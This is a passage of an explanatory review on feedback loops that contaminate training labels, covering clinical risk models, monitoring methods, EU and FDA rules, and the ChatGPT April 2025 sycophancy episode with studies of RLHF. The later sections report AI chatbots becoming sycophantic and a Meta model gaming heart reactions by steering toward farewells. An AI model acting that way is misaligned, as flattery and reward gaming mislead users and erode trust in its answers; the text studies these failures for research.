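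- Among patients with the same score, and any other characteristics that the analysis takes into account, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
- Doctors choose sicker or healthier patients to treat, but this distorts the measured risk by the same amount throughout the monitoring period.

The second condition allows the measured risk to be wrong as long as the error stays the same. Suppose the true risk in the flagged group is 40%, but doctors treat the sickest patients and only 20% of the others deteriorate. If the true risk falls to 30% and the error stays the same, the measured risk among untreated patients falls to 10%, so the hospital still detects the 10-point drop. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues rightly reject fitting a new model to untreated patients, but detecting a change is easier than estimating a risk.

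Feng, Gossmann and colleagues detect changes with a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method from industrial quality control. After each untreated patient, the method compares the outcome with the risk expected at that patient's score and adds the difference to a running total. Chance differences tend to cancel out, but a lasting change in calibration makes the total grow. The method raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The researchers set this limit by simulating many sequences of patients in which nothing changes, which keeps the rate of false alarms near a chosen level, such as 10%.

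The method works less well when doctors rely heavily on the model. In a simulation where calibration worsened most among high-risk patients, greater trust in the model delayed the alarm because doctors left few high-risk patients untreated. An alternative method, which reweights untreated patients by their probability of going without treatment, never detected the change at the highest level of trust. When calibration worsened among both the highest-risk and the lowest-risk patients, trust made little difference because many low-risk patients still went untreated.

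The researchers also tried the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Monitoring started in December 2019, and the method raised an alarm in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. The test shows that the method can raise an alarm when real conditions change. It does not show how well the method works in a feedback loop, because the model had not influenced these patients' treatment.

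When the researchers retrained the model continually, the monitor raised no alarm and the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. Both figures are close to chance, so a model can pass a calibration check and still be little help in choosing whom to treat.

### Choosing what to monitor

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compare monitoring strategies in simulations of a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After each prediction, a doctor either books an early follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. The hospital can monitor the overall PPV and NPV, the same measures in particular subgroups, or whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any subgroup. For each option, it can use ordinary records or randomly assign follow-up appointments.

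In all 12 simulated settings, the model became less accurate partway through. Checking for overly extreme predictions was consistently the most sensitive of the methods that accounted for doctors' decisions. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may mean the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

The naive method, which ignored how doctors chose patients for follow-up, raised an alarm fastest when the model became less accurate for everyone, but it was among the slowest in other settings. It was fast in the first case partly because the measured PPV had already dropped when the hospital began using the model. A hospital that judged the method only by its fastest result might think it was the best one.

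Choosing follow-up appointments at random sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because random assignment left fewer patients in that group. The researchers conclude that checking ordinary records for overly extreme predictions would be a reasonable strategy for this model. This strategy still requires the records to include whatever influenced doctors' decisions.

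Ansari and colleagues object that the two methods from Feng and her co-authors can detect a change but do not estimate its size, and that the method for monitoring PPV and NPV applies only when the treatment is introduced together with the model. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Suppose doctors would have treated 50 of the 200 flagged patients even without the model and prevented ten deteriorations. Then 80 flagged patients would deteriorate without the model, a PPV of 40%, but 90 would deteriorate if nobody gave the treatment, a PPV of 45%. Ansari and colleagues use the first figure, while Feng and her co-authors monitor something closer to the second. A hospital that wants to know what the model adds to usual care needs the first.

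Kopanitsa recommends also monitoring signs that don't depend on outcomes, such as missing inputs and late laboratory results. In the four systems he followed, these signs gave early warning of trouble, while outcome labels arrived late. They also avoid the problem of treatment making a true case look like a false alarm. But they reveal only some faults, and predictions can be inaccurate even when the inputs are complete and on time.

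### When treatment becomes an input to the model

Sperrin and colleagues criticised another apparent solution, which is to give the model data on who received treatment. Ansari and colleagues later added that this can increase the gap between predictions and recorded outcomes, because a model may learn to associate treatment with danger.

Suppose 200 patients look identical in the data. Doctors can see that 50 of them are very ill, with an 80% risk of deteriorating, and treat them. The treatment halves their risk to 40%, so 20 deteriorate. The other 150 have a 20% risk and go untreated, and 30 of them deteriorate.

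A model that includes treatment as an input estimates a 40% risk for treated patients and a 20% risk for untreated patients, even though treatment halves the risk. Suppose the hospital uses the model and doctors treat all 200 patients.

| Model | Predicted deteriorations | Actual deteriorations | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment as an input | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| With treatment as an input | 80 | 35 | 45 |

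Including treatment triples the error. Including it would help if the data also recorded everything that made the 50 patients look ill to their doctors, because the model could then compare treated and untreated patients who were equally sick. Ansari and colleagues note that published prediction models rarely meet this condition, because their developers chose the inputs to predict outcomes well rather than to estimate the effect of treatment.

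### European and American rules on updating

The European Union's AI Act mentions feedback loops directly. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale must eliminate or reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

This wording may leave out some cases in which labels become contaminated. It covers systems that continue to learn, but it is less clear whether it covers a fixed model whose developer trains a successor on new records every few years. It also refers to biased outputs, but a correct warning can contaminate a label too.

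Article 15 also requires developers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions and to make sure it performs consistently throughout its life. In the 1,000-patient example, a developer could truthfully state a PPV of 40%, and a hospital that used the model successfully would measure 20%. Distinguishing this drop from a real decline would require a correction or data from patients whose scores nobody saw.

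These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the later date applies to medical devices, which previously had a date of 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets the Commission limit requirements that duplicate existing product law, so the duties for medical devices could still change.

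In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers get approval for planned updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises them to describe their planned changes, how they will develop and test them, and what effects they expect. The 2024 version of this guidance, which is not legally binding, includes retraining on new data among the changes that may be suitable. It also allows for updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that developers set limits on them.

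The 2024 version recommends that developers explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that performance reflects current patients and the current standard of care. But if that standard includes responding to the model's alerts, replacing the older data removes the evidence of what happened to patients without the alerts.

Under the same guidance, developers are asked to consider whether the reference standard, the label they use to train and test the model, comes from the best available way of establishing the truth. They could reasonably answer yes for a label such as death in hospital. The label correctly records what happened to the patient, but checking its accuracy would not show that the patient survived because of an alert.

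The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says a change that follows the plan needs no further application if the device remains safe and effective. Ordinary accuracy figures cannot show that a warning model remains safe and effective.

The FDA has also drafted broader guidance on AI devices. *FDA issues draft guidance*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that it covers how developers should describe their plans for monitoring performance after sale. An FDA agenda lists the guidance as not yet final. FDA scientists co-wrote both of the 2024 papers on monitoring led by Feng, so some of the agency's staff have studied the problem closely, although the papers do not represent its official position.

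## Using randomised trials and causal models to recover clean labels

Ansari and colleagues' correction needs a reliable estimate of how well a treatment works, which hospital records rarely provide. A randomised trial can provide one because chance decides who gets the treatment. The trial also provides outcome labels that the treatment cannot have contaminated, because the control group goes without it.

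*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows how to use a randomised trial to evaluate a predictive model. Staff at Michigan Medicine, a large academic hospital, telephone some patients after discharge to prevent readmission. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model from the software company Epic predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days better than the LACE index, the score it already used. The calls complicate this comparison because a call that prevents a readmission makes a correct prediction look like a false alarm. Pausing all calls would have solved this problem but left the callers idle, so the hospital randomly chose 876 of 1,518 patients to receive calls and did not call the other 642.

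### Why pooling the two groups misleads

Suppose a larger trial has two groups of 1,000 patients, with the same mix in each. This example exaggerates the effect of the calls to make the arithmetic clear.

| Patients | Number in each group | Readmitted without calls | Readmitted with calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated medication | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Advanced lung disease | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 20 | 20 |

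One model flags patients with complicated medication and another flags those with lung disease. To decide whom to phone, the hospital wants the model that better predicts which patients would be readmitted if nobody called them.

| Model | AUROC, control group | AUROC, group with calls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags complicated medication | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Flags lung disease | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

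The control group correctly shows that the medication model is better. Averaging the two groups reverses the ranking, because the calls prevented most of the readmissions that the medication model had correctly predicted. A hospital that relied on the average would then phone the lung patients, whom the calls don't help.

Putting all 2,000 patients into one dataset creates further errors. The AUROC compares pairs of patients, and some comparisons would then pair a patient who had a call with one who did not. Chen and colleagues show that the combined AUROC is a weighted average of four AUROCs, only one of which is correct. If the groups are equal in size, the correct AUROC gets a quarter of the weight.

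For the simpler method of averaging the two groups' AUROCs, they derive the expected result:

average = (1 − α) × true AUROC + 0.5α + βσ.

Here α and β depend on the trial but not on the model, and σ is the covariance between a patient's rank in the model's scores and the change in that patient's risk from treatment. If treatment lowers risk, σ is most negative for a model that gives its highest scores to the patients who benefit most, so averaging puts that model at a disadvantage. The model with the higher average is the wrong choice whenever its lead is smaller than β times the difference between its σ and the other model's. In the example, the lung model is the wrong choice because its lead of 0.09 is below the threshold of 0.15.

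### Reweighting the treated group

Scoring the models on the control group alone avoids this bias, since randomisation makes the control group representative of everyone in the trial. But at Michigan Medicine it would mean discarding 58% of the patients. Chen and colleagues developed nuisance parameter weighting to keep them. (A nuisance parameter is a quantity that statisticians have to estimate on the way to the one they want.) The method has five steps:

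1. Calculate the model's AUROC in the control group in the usual way.
2. Use the control group to estimate each treated patient's risk without a call. A patient with a 50% risk then counts as half a readmission and half a non-readmission, whatever actually happened. Calculate an AUROC from these weights.
3. Estimate how much a call changes each patient's risk, and use this to adjust the treated patients' actual outcomes. If y is 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise, and τ is the change in risk, the patient counts as y − τ readmissions and 1 − y + τ non-readmissions. Calculate another AUROC from these weights.
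4. Average the AUROCs from steps 2 and 3 to reduce the random error in each.
5. Average the result with the control group's AUROC, weighting each by its group's share of the patients.

For patients with complicated medication, a call changes the risk by −0.4. In step 3, the 10 who were readmitted despite a call count as 1.4 readmissions each, and the other 90 count as 0.4 each. The total is 14 + 36 = 50, the same as in the control group. A weight of 1.4 readmissions makes no sense for one person, but the totals are right. Step 2 also gives 50, because each of the 100 patients has a 50% risk. Both sets of weights therefore give the correct AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.65, although nobody knows which 40 patients the calls kept out of hospital.

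### How much the treated patients add

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first was artificial, so they knew the true AUROC of each of 65 models. They drew samples of 200 patients from it to imitate a small trial. With good estimates of risk and treatment effect, their method had a smaller average error than either scoring on controls alone or simple averaging. With poor estimates, it still beat scoring on controls alone for most models, but it beat simple averaging only for models with a true AUROC of about 0.7 or more.

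The second dataset covered 15,806 urinary infections, each tested in a laboratory for resistance to several antibiotics. The researchers could therefore simulate a trial by randomly assigning each patient one of two drugs and hiding the result for the other. With samples of up to 1,000 patients, reweighting ranked 31 models more accurately than using the control group alone, while simple averaging ranked them less accurately. This tested the statistical methods more than their use on contaminated labels, because the "treatment effect" was only the difference in resistance between the two drugs.

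The third was the readmission trial. The researchers asked how many patients the hospital would need for an 80% chance of detecting that Epic's model was better than LACE. If it used only the controls, it would need more than 1,000 patients, 423 of them controls. With reweighting, it would need 200.

The fivefold saving is weaker evidence than it looks. Simple averaging is biased, yet it needed only about 500 patients to reach significance, so reaching significance quickly doesn't prove that a method is right. The calls also had little measurable effect. Readmission was 17.4% with calls and 19.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there were probably few contaminated labels to correct. A sample of 200 contains only about 85 controls, of whom about 16 were readmitted, and the estimates in step 2 would rest on those few cases. Step 2 also ignores what happened to the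 treated patients, so it favours whichever model matches the estimates. Chen and colleagues advise users to check the quality of these estimates rigorously first.

### Risk under a stated treatment plan

Most hospitals have no suitable trial, and their models learn from ordinary records in which some patients had treatment and others did not. van Geloven and colleagues call the result a risk "under current care", meaning the risk if doctors go on treating people as they did when the data were collected. A doctor who is deciding whether to start a treatment needs a different figure, which they call a prediction under intervention: the risk if this patient follows a stated treatment plan. For a plan of no treatment, it is

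E[Y | X, do(no treatment)].

This also differs from the risk without the model, which assumes usual care rather than no treatment.

QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding who should take a statin, predicts the risk of heart disease and stroke over ten years. Its developers did not account for statins that people started during those years. A patient may therefore have a low score because similar people later took statins, and the patient's risk without a statin could be considerably higher.

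Adding treatment as an input does not solve this. van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure tablets into a New Zealand model, which predicted an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. When they changed only the tablet entry, to say she took none, the predicted risk fell to 8%. The tablets almost certainly don't cause the extra risk. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include.

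A model fitted only to treated patients can't show whether a patient would do better with treatment than without it. In a review of 58 studies of models for patients on ECMO, every study used only patients who received it, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, used records of 43,190 people who joined the American liver transplant waiting list to predict the risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% with no transplant and 11.7% with an immediate one. Someone allocating a liver could compare the two predicted risks for each patient on the list.

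### Counting some untreated patients more than once

An analyst has to use data from untreated people to estimate the risk if nobody were treated. These people are usually healthier than average, so the analyst gives more weight to those who resemble the treated patients. This method is called inverse-probability weighting, and Schoeffer and colleagues also tried it on the coma records.

Suppose 100 patients have severe disease, with a 40% risk of heart attack if untreated, and 100 have mild disease, with a 10% risk. Without treatment, 50 of the 200 (25%) would have a heart attack. Doctors treat 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones.

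| Disease | Untreated patients | Heart attacks among them | Weight | Weighted heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 of 100 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Mild | 80 of 100 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| All | 100 of 200 | 16 | | 50 |

Dropping the treated patients without weighting gives a risk of 16%, because most of those who remain have mild disease. With weighting, each untreated severe patient counts five times, to represent four treated ones as well. The weighted total is 50 out of 200, the correct 25%. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* that the general formula for the weight is 1/(1 − p), where p is the patient's estimated probability of treatment.

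If people can start treatment at any time, the analyst tracks each person only until they depart from the treatment plan being studied, then gives more weight to similar people who are still following it.

Developers need the weights both to fit a model and to score it. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, simulated what happens when developers use the weights only for fitting. The simulation compared an ordinary model with one weighted to predict outcomes without treatment. The ordinary model had a smaller mean squared error when scored against the recorded outcomes (2.9 versus 5.5), but a larger one when scored against the outcomes patients would have had without treatment (3.6 versus 1.0). A developer relying on the recorded outcomes would therefore have chosen the worse model. Using the weights for scoring as well recovered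 both models' true errors.

Boyer and colleagues then applied the method to an American study of heart disease to predict risk without statins. The ordinary model again scored slightly better on the recorded outcomes, and the weighted model scored better after correction. Three correction methods put the weighted model's error at 0.085, 0.087 and 0.099. They should agree if all their assumptions hold, so at least one probably relied on a wrong model of who took statins or who became ill. The 0.087 estimate comes from a "doubly robust" method, which combines these two models and needs only one of them to be right.

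### What the weights require

The data must record the reasons for treatment, or at least every reason that also affects the outcome. Suppose the doctors in the example could see which severe patients were most ill and treated them, leaving only 20 severe patients untreated, whose risk was 20%. Four of those 20 would have heart attacks, which the weights would count as 20. The estimate for all 200 patients would then be 15% instead of 25%, only slightly better than the 12% the analyst would get without weights. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the records. But the finished model doesn't need all of these reasons as inputs. A developer can use a long list of laboratory results to calculate the weights and still build a model that needs only age and blood pressure.

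The other main requirement is that some patients of every kind go untreated, which statisticians call overlap or positivity. If doctors treated 99 of the 100 severe patients, the one untreated patient would count 100 times, and the estimated risk for the whole group would be either 0% or 100%. If they treated all 100, weighting could not help because there would be no untreated patients to weight.

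When doctors follow a model closely, the risk scores of treated and untreated patients stop overlapping. If doctors treat everyone whose score is above a threshold and nobody else, the records contain no information about what happens to high-scoring patients without treatment. Michigan Medicine had this problem, since hospitals often offer help after discharge to everyone with a LACE index above 10. Weighting works best when doctors regularly ignore the model, which is also when the model contaminates the fewest labels. In simulations by Pajouheshnia and colleagues, weighting gave wrong results when patients above a certain risk nearly always received treatment.

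Keogh and Van Geloven deliberately broke these and other assumptions in their simulations. Weighting then gave biased results, but in 58 of 64 comparisons the bias was smaller than when they scored only the patients who happened to follow the plan. An imperfect correction is therefore often better than none. It can also give false confidence, since analysts can check the data for overlap but can't tell whether doctors had unrecorded reasons for their treatment decisions.

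### When doctors always follow the score

Clinicians who strictly follow a threshold treat patients who score just above it but not the very similar patients who score just below. The difference between the two groups' outcomes estimates the effect of treatment. This approach, known as regression discontinuity, ordinarily requires the model and the threshold to stay fixed. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that change, by calculating what each patient would have scored under earlier versions. In one simulation, a clinic adjusted its threshold after every 100 patients so that it referred about 30% of patients for preventive care. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7.

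The result applies only to patients near the threshold. High-risk patients far above it may benefit much more or much less, and their untreated risk is the most important for a new model to learn.

Developers can also take the treatment effect from a trial conducted elsewhere. Suppose all patients with high scores get a treatment that halves risk, and 20% of them have a heart attack. Their untreated risk would then be 40%. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) recommends testing such models with treatment effects 10% or 20% larger and smaller than assumed. In this example, the untreated risk would be 33% if the treatment cuts risk by 40%, and 50% if it cuts risk by 60%. Reporting this range at least shows how much the label depends on the assumed effect.

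### Accuracy, benefit and retraining

A hospital needs different data to answer each of three questions: whether a model's predictions are accurate, whether using the model helps patients, and whether the hospital's records are fit for training the next version.

| Question | Trial that randomises treatment | Trial that randomises access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Are the predictions accurate? | Yes, for risk with and without treatment | Partly: the group without access shows the risk without the model |
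| Does using the model help patients? | Only if doctors would follow its advice | Yes, for the version tested |
| Are the labels fit for retraining? | Yes, if the new model predicts risk under one of the trial's treatments | Only those from the group without access, for risk without the model |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomise access to new models, which directly test whether using the model helps. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should aim to establish this, because measures such as the AUROC are unconnected to the effect of using a model. They also recommend silent trials, in which nobody sees the predictions. Such trials can therefore test accuracy without contaminating any labels, but they cannot show a benefit.

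A trial that randomises access to a model can't directly test a prediction such as "30% survival with treatment and 10% without". *From algorithms to action* explains that doctors in both groups still choose whom to treat, so treated and untreated patients differ in more than their treatment. Testing those two figures requires a trial that randomises the treatment itself. Such a trial can also indicate whether the model would help, if analysts calculate the average outcome among patients who received the treatment the model would have recommended. This calculation assumes that doctors would always follow the model's recommendations, whereas a trial of access does not need that assumption.

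*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* suggests target trial emulation when no trial is possible. Researchers write a protocol for the trial they would ideally run, including what staff do after an alert, and then imitate it as closely as existing records allow. This prevents some mistakes, such as starting to follow treated and untreated patients at different points in their illness. The records must still contain the reasons for treatment.

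A trial's estimate of benefit also applies only to the version of the model that doctors used in the trial. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) studied how much researchers can learn about an updated model from an old trial. Suppose the trial's model sent an alert for every risk above 30%, and the new one sends alerts above 20%. No patient between 20% and 30% had an alert in the trial, so nobody knows how doctors would respond to one or whether it would help. If these patients make up a tenth of the total, their survival under the new model could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%, which leaves a range of ten percentage points for survival across all patients. Chen and Oberst can narrow the range for other patients by assuming that an alert from a more accurate model never leads to a worse outcome than the same alert from a less accurate one. They recommend including several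 models in the original trial, which makes it possible to test that assumption and leaves fewer patients for whom the effect of an alert is untested.

In a trial of access to a model's scores, the patients whose doctors could not see the scores are the useful ones for retraining, because they serve the same purpose as a hold-out set. Patients whose doctors had access contribute contaminated labels, however well the trial was run. When the trial ends and every doctor gets access, the hospital stops collecting clean labels. A developer who wants to retrain the model five years later will have only old clean labels unless the hospital withholds some scores again.

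## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: training on ratings from the model's own users

Hospital labels such as death and readmission record events, but a chatbot's developer often has only people's opinions to train on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score highly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT that it had trained partly on ratings from ChatGPT's own users. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the chatbot had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

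### How ratings become rewards

In the usual form of RLHF, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Although a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one answer, a reward model can learn to predict it too. The developer then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

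*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that this second step can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. In the paper's idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees with it 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 27% of the time. With β at 5, it agrees 65% of the time, although the raters' preference hasn't changed.

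### The update and the rollback

OpenAI published two accounts in the week of the rollback. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering, for example, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving memory of past conversations and fresher data.

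Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but a made-up example can illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction one point above flattery, and the thumbs signal scores flattery two points above the correction. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the correction's combined score is 0.7 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 40%, flattery's combined score is 0.2 points higher, even though each signal still gives the same scores.

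OpenAI had checked the update in three ways that bear on sycophancy:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style.

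OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called the release the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about a day.

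The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model trained to get users' approval will probably get it in a test as well. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test in which researchers at Meta saw this happen. They trained a chat model partly to earn heart reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. The version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%.

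After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional early trial for some users, and announce even small updates. In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now heavily weight long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either account that it had stopped using thumbs ratings.

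The accounts also leave it unclear how new this use of ratings was. The longer one says the update "introduced" the signal, while the shorter one describes OpenAI as already using thumbs ratings to shape its models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using them this way for the first time after collecting them for a couple of years.

Some of the trouble began before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

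### Biased, selected and influenced ratings

User ratings can mislead a developer in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Problem | What goes wrong | How to detect it | Evidence in OpenAI's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | People rate flattering answers above better ones | Compare ratings with expert checks of the same answers | OpenAI says this sometimes happens, without figures |
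| Selection | Only some people rate, and only some conversations | Ask a random sample of users to rate | None |
| Influence | Using an earlier model changed how people rate | Have people with and without that experience rate the same answers | None |

A biased rating accurately records what someone liked, but it becomes a bad label when the developer treats it as a measure of quality. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models for a bias toward agreeing with the user. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's first answer. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average.

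They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Optimising harder against the reward model, by choosing from more answers, made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest.

Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to bias because the person rating the answer also wrote the prompt. Someone with a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, whereas a hired rater judging a stranger's conversation may not share the misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models trained on these ratings more sycophantic, but they have not tested it.

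The messages that users rate can be a small and unrepresentative sample. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart reaction, and the hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations with the chatbot. Han and colleagues labelled every other message 0, so an answer that someone liked without reacting to it had the same label as one they disliked.

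Suppose 90% of people are satisfied with answers about tax and 60% with chats about loneliness. If satisfied people leave a heart on 1 in 2,000 tax answers and 1 in 200 loneliness chats, the recorded rates are 0.045% of all tax answers and 0.3% of all loneliness chats. The loneliness chats then have a rate almost seven times higher, even though fewer people were satisfied with them.

A chatbot can use the manner of one kind of conversation in another, even though it doesn't control what people ask about. Meta's users often left a heart as a conversation ended, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. After training, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and one of the trained models answered a greeting with a farewell.

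Influence is the problem that contaminates labels, because having used an earlier version of the model changes how a person rates the same answer. Months of praise from the model might make a plain answer seem cold, so the user gives it a thumbs-down. The user might instead grow tired of praise and give flattering answers a thumbs-down, so we can't assume which way the effect goes.

OpenAI's accounts do not establish that this happened. The ratings behind the update came from people who had used earlier versions of ChatGPT, but the company published no comparison between people with more and less exposure to those versions. It also doesn't say that it trained a later model on ratings from the few days when the sycophantic version was in use. It comes closest in its shorter account, where it says it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". That could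 mean users' tastes change, or only that an answer can please someone today and disappoint them next month.

An A/B test could have settled whether using the new model changed people's judgement. After some weeks, OpenAI could have asked people from both groups to rate the same answers without saying which model wrote them. A consistent difference between the groups' ratings would have shown that it did. Other researchers have run experiments on raters whose judgement changes, some with simulated users, but these can't show what happened in April 2025.

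### Where in training sycophancy arises

OpenAI's explanation fits a common view that chatbots become sycophantic because developers train them on human preferences. Several studies in 2026 tested this view on open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. In the preference stage, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

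*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge. It tested three small models after each stage, using three published benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user argues against it. The second measures how often a model sides with a user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures social sycophancy, such as validating someone who was in the wrong.

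| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Sides with opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
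| Sides with opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social sycophancy: OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social sycophancy: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After SFT, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after the preference stage, and at least 85% of its final score. Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy comes from pre-training and SFT, and that developers' choices of training data may therefore be more to blame than users' preferences.

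These percentages understate how much the later stages mattered, at least on the opinion test. A model that agreed with users at random would score 50%, so the excess over 50% is a better measure. By that measure, OLMo 3 had 68% of its final sycophancy after SFT, rather than 85%. Most of the rest came from a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which involves no human preferences.

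Yang and colleagues also found a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user, and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. SFT and preference examples had broadly similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all used for SFT.

However, counting examples may understate the influence of the preference stage, because in that stage a model learns from the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones.

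*Don't Blame The Preferences* appeared in November, but an August study of the same OLMo 3 model had already found a large effect at the preference stage. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then objected to its correct answers in 11 different ways. The model gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after the preference stage.

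Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to pairs in which a large model had written the better answer and a very small model the worse one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. When they swapped the labels, so that OLMo 3 learned to prefer the small model's answers, its rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. The training pairs contained no obvious examples of a model giving in, so a developer reading them would not have noticed the problem.

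The two studies probably differ on OLMo 3 because they applied different kinds of pressure. Yang and colleagues used arguments for a particular wrong answer, some with invented citations. After SFT, the model already switched to the wrong answer in response to 60% of them, so the rate had less room to rise. Both studies found that the preference stage made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to change correct answers. The stage's effect therefore seems to depend on which answers the developer trains the model to prefer.

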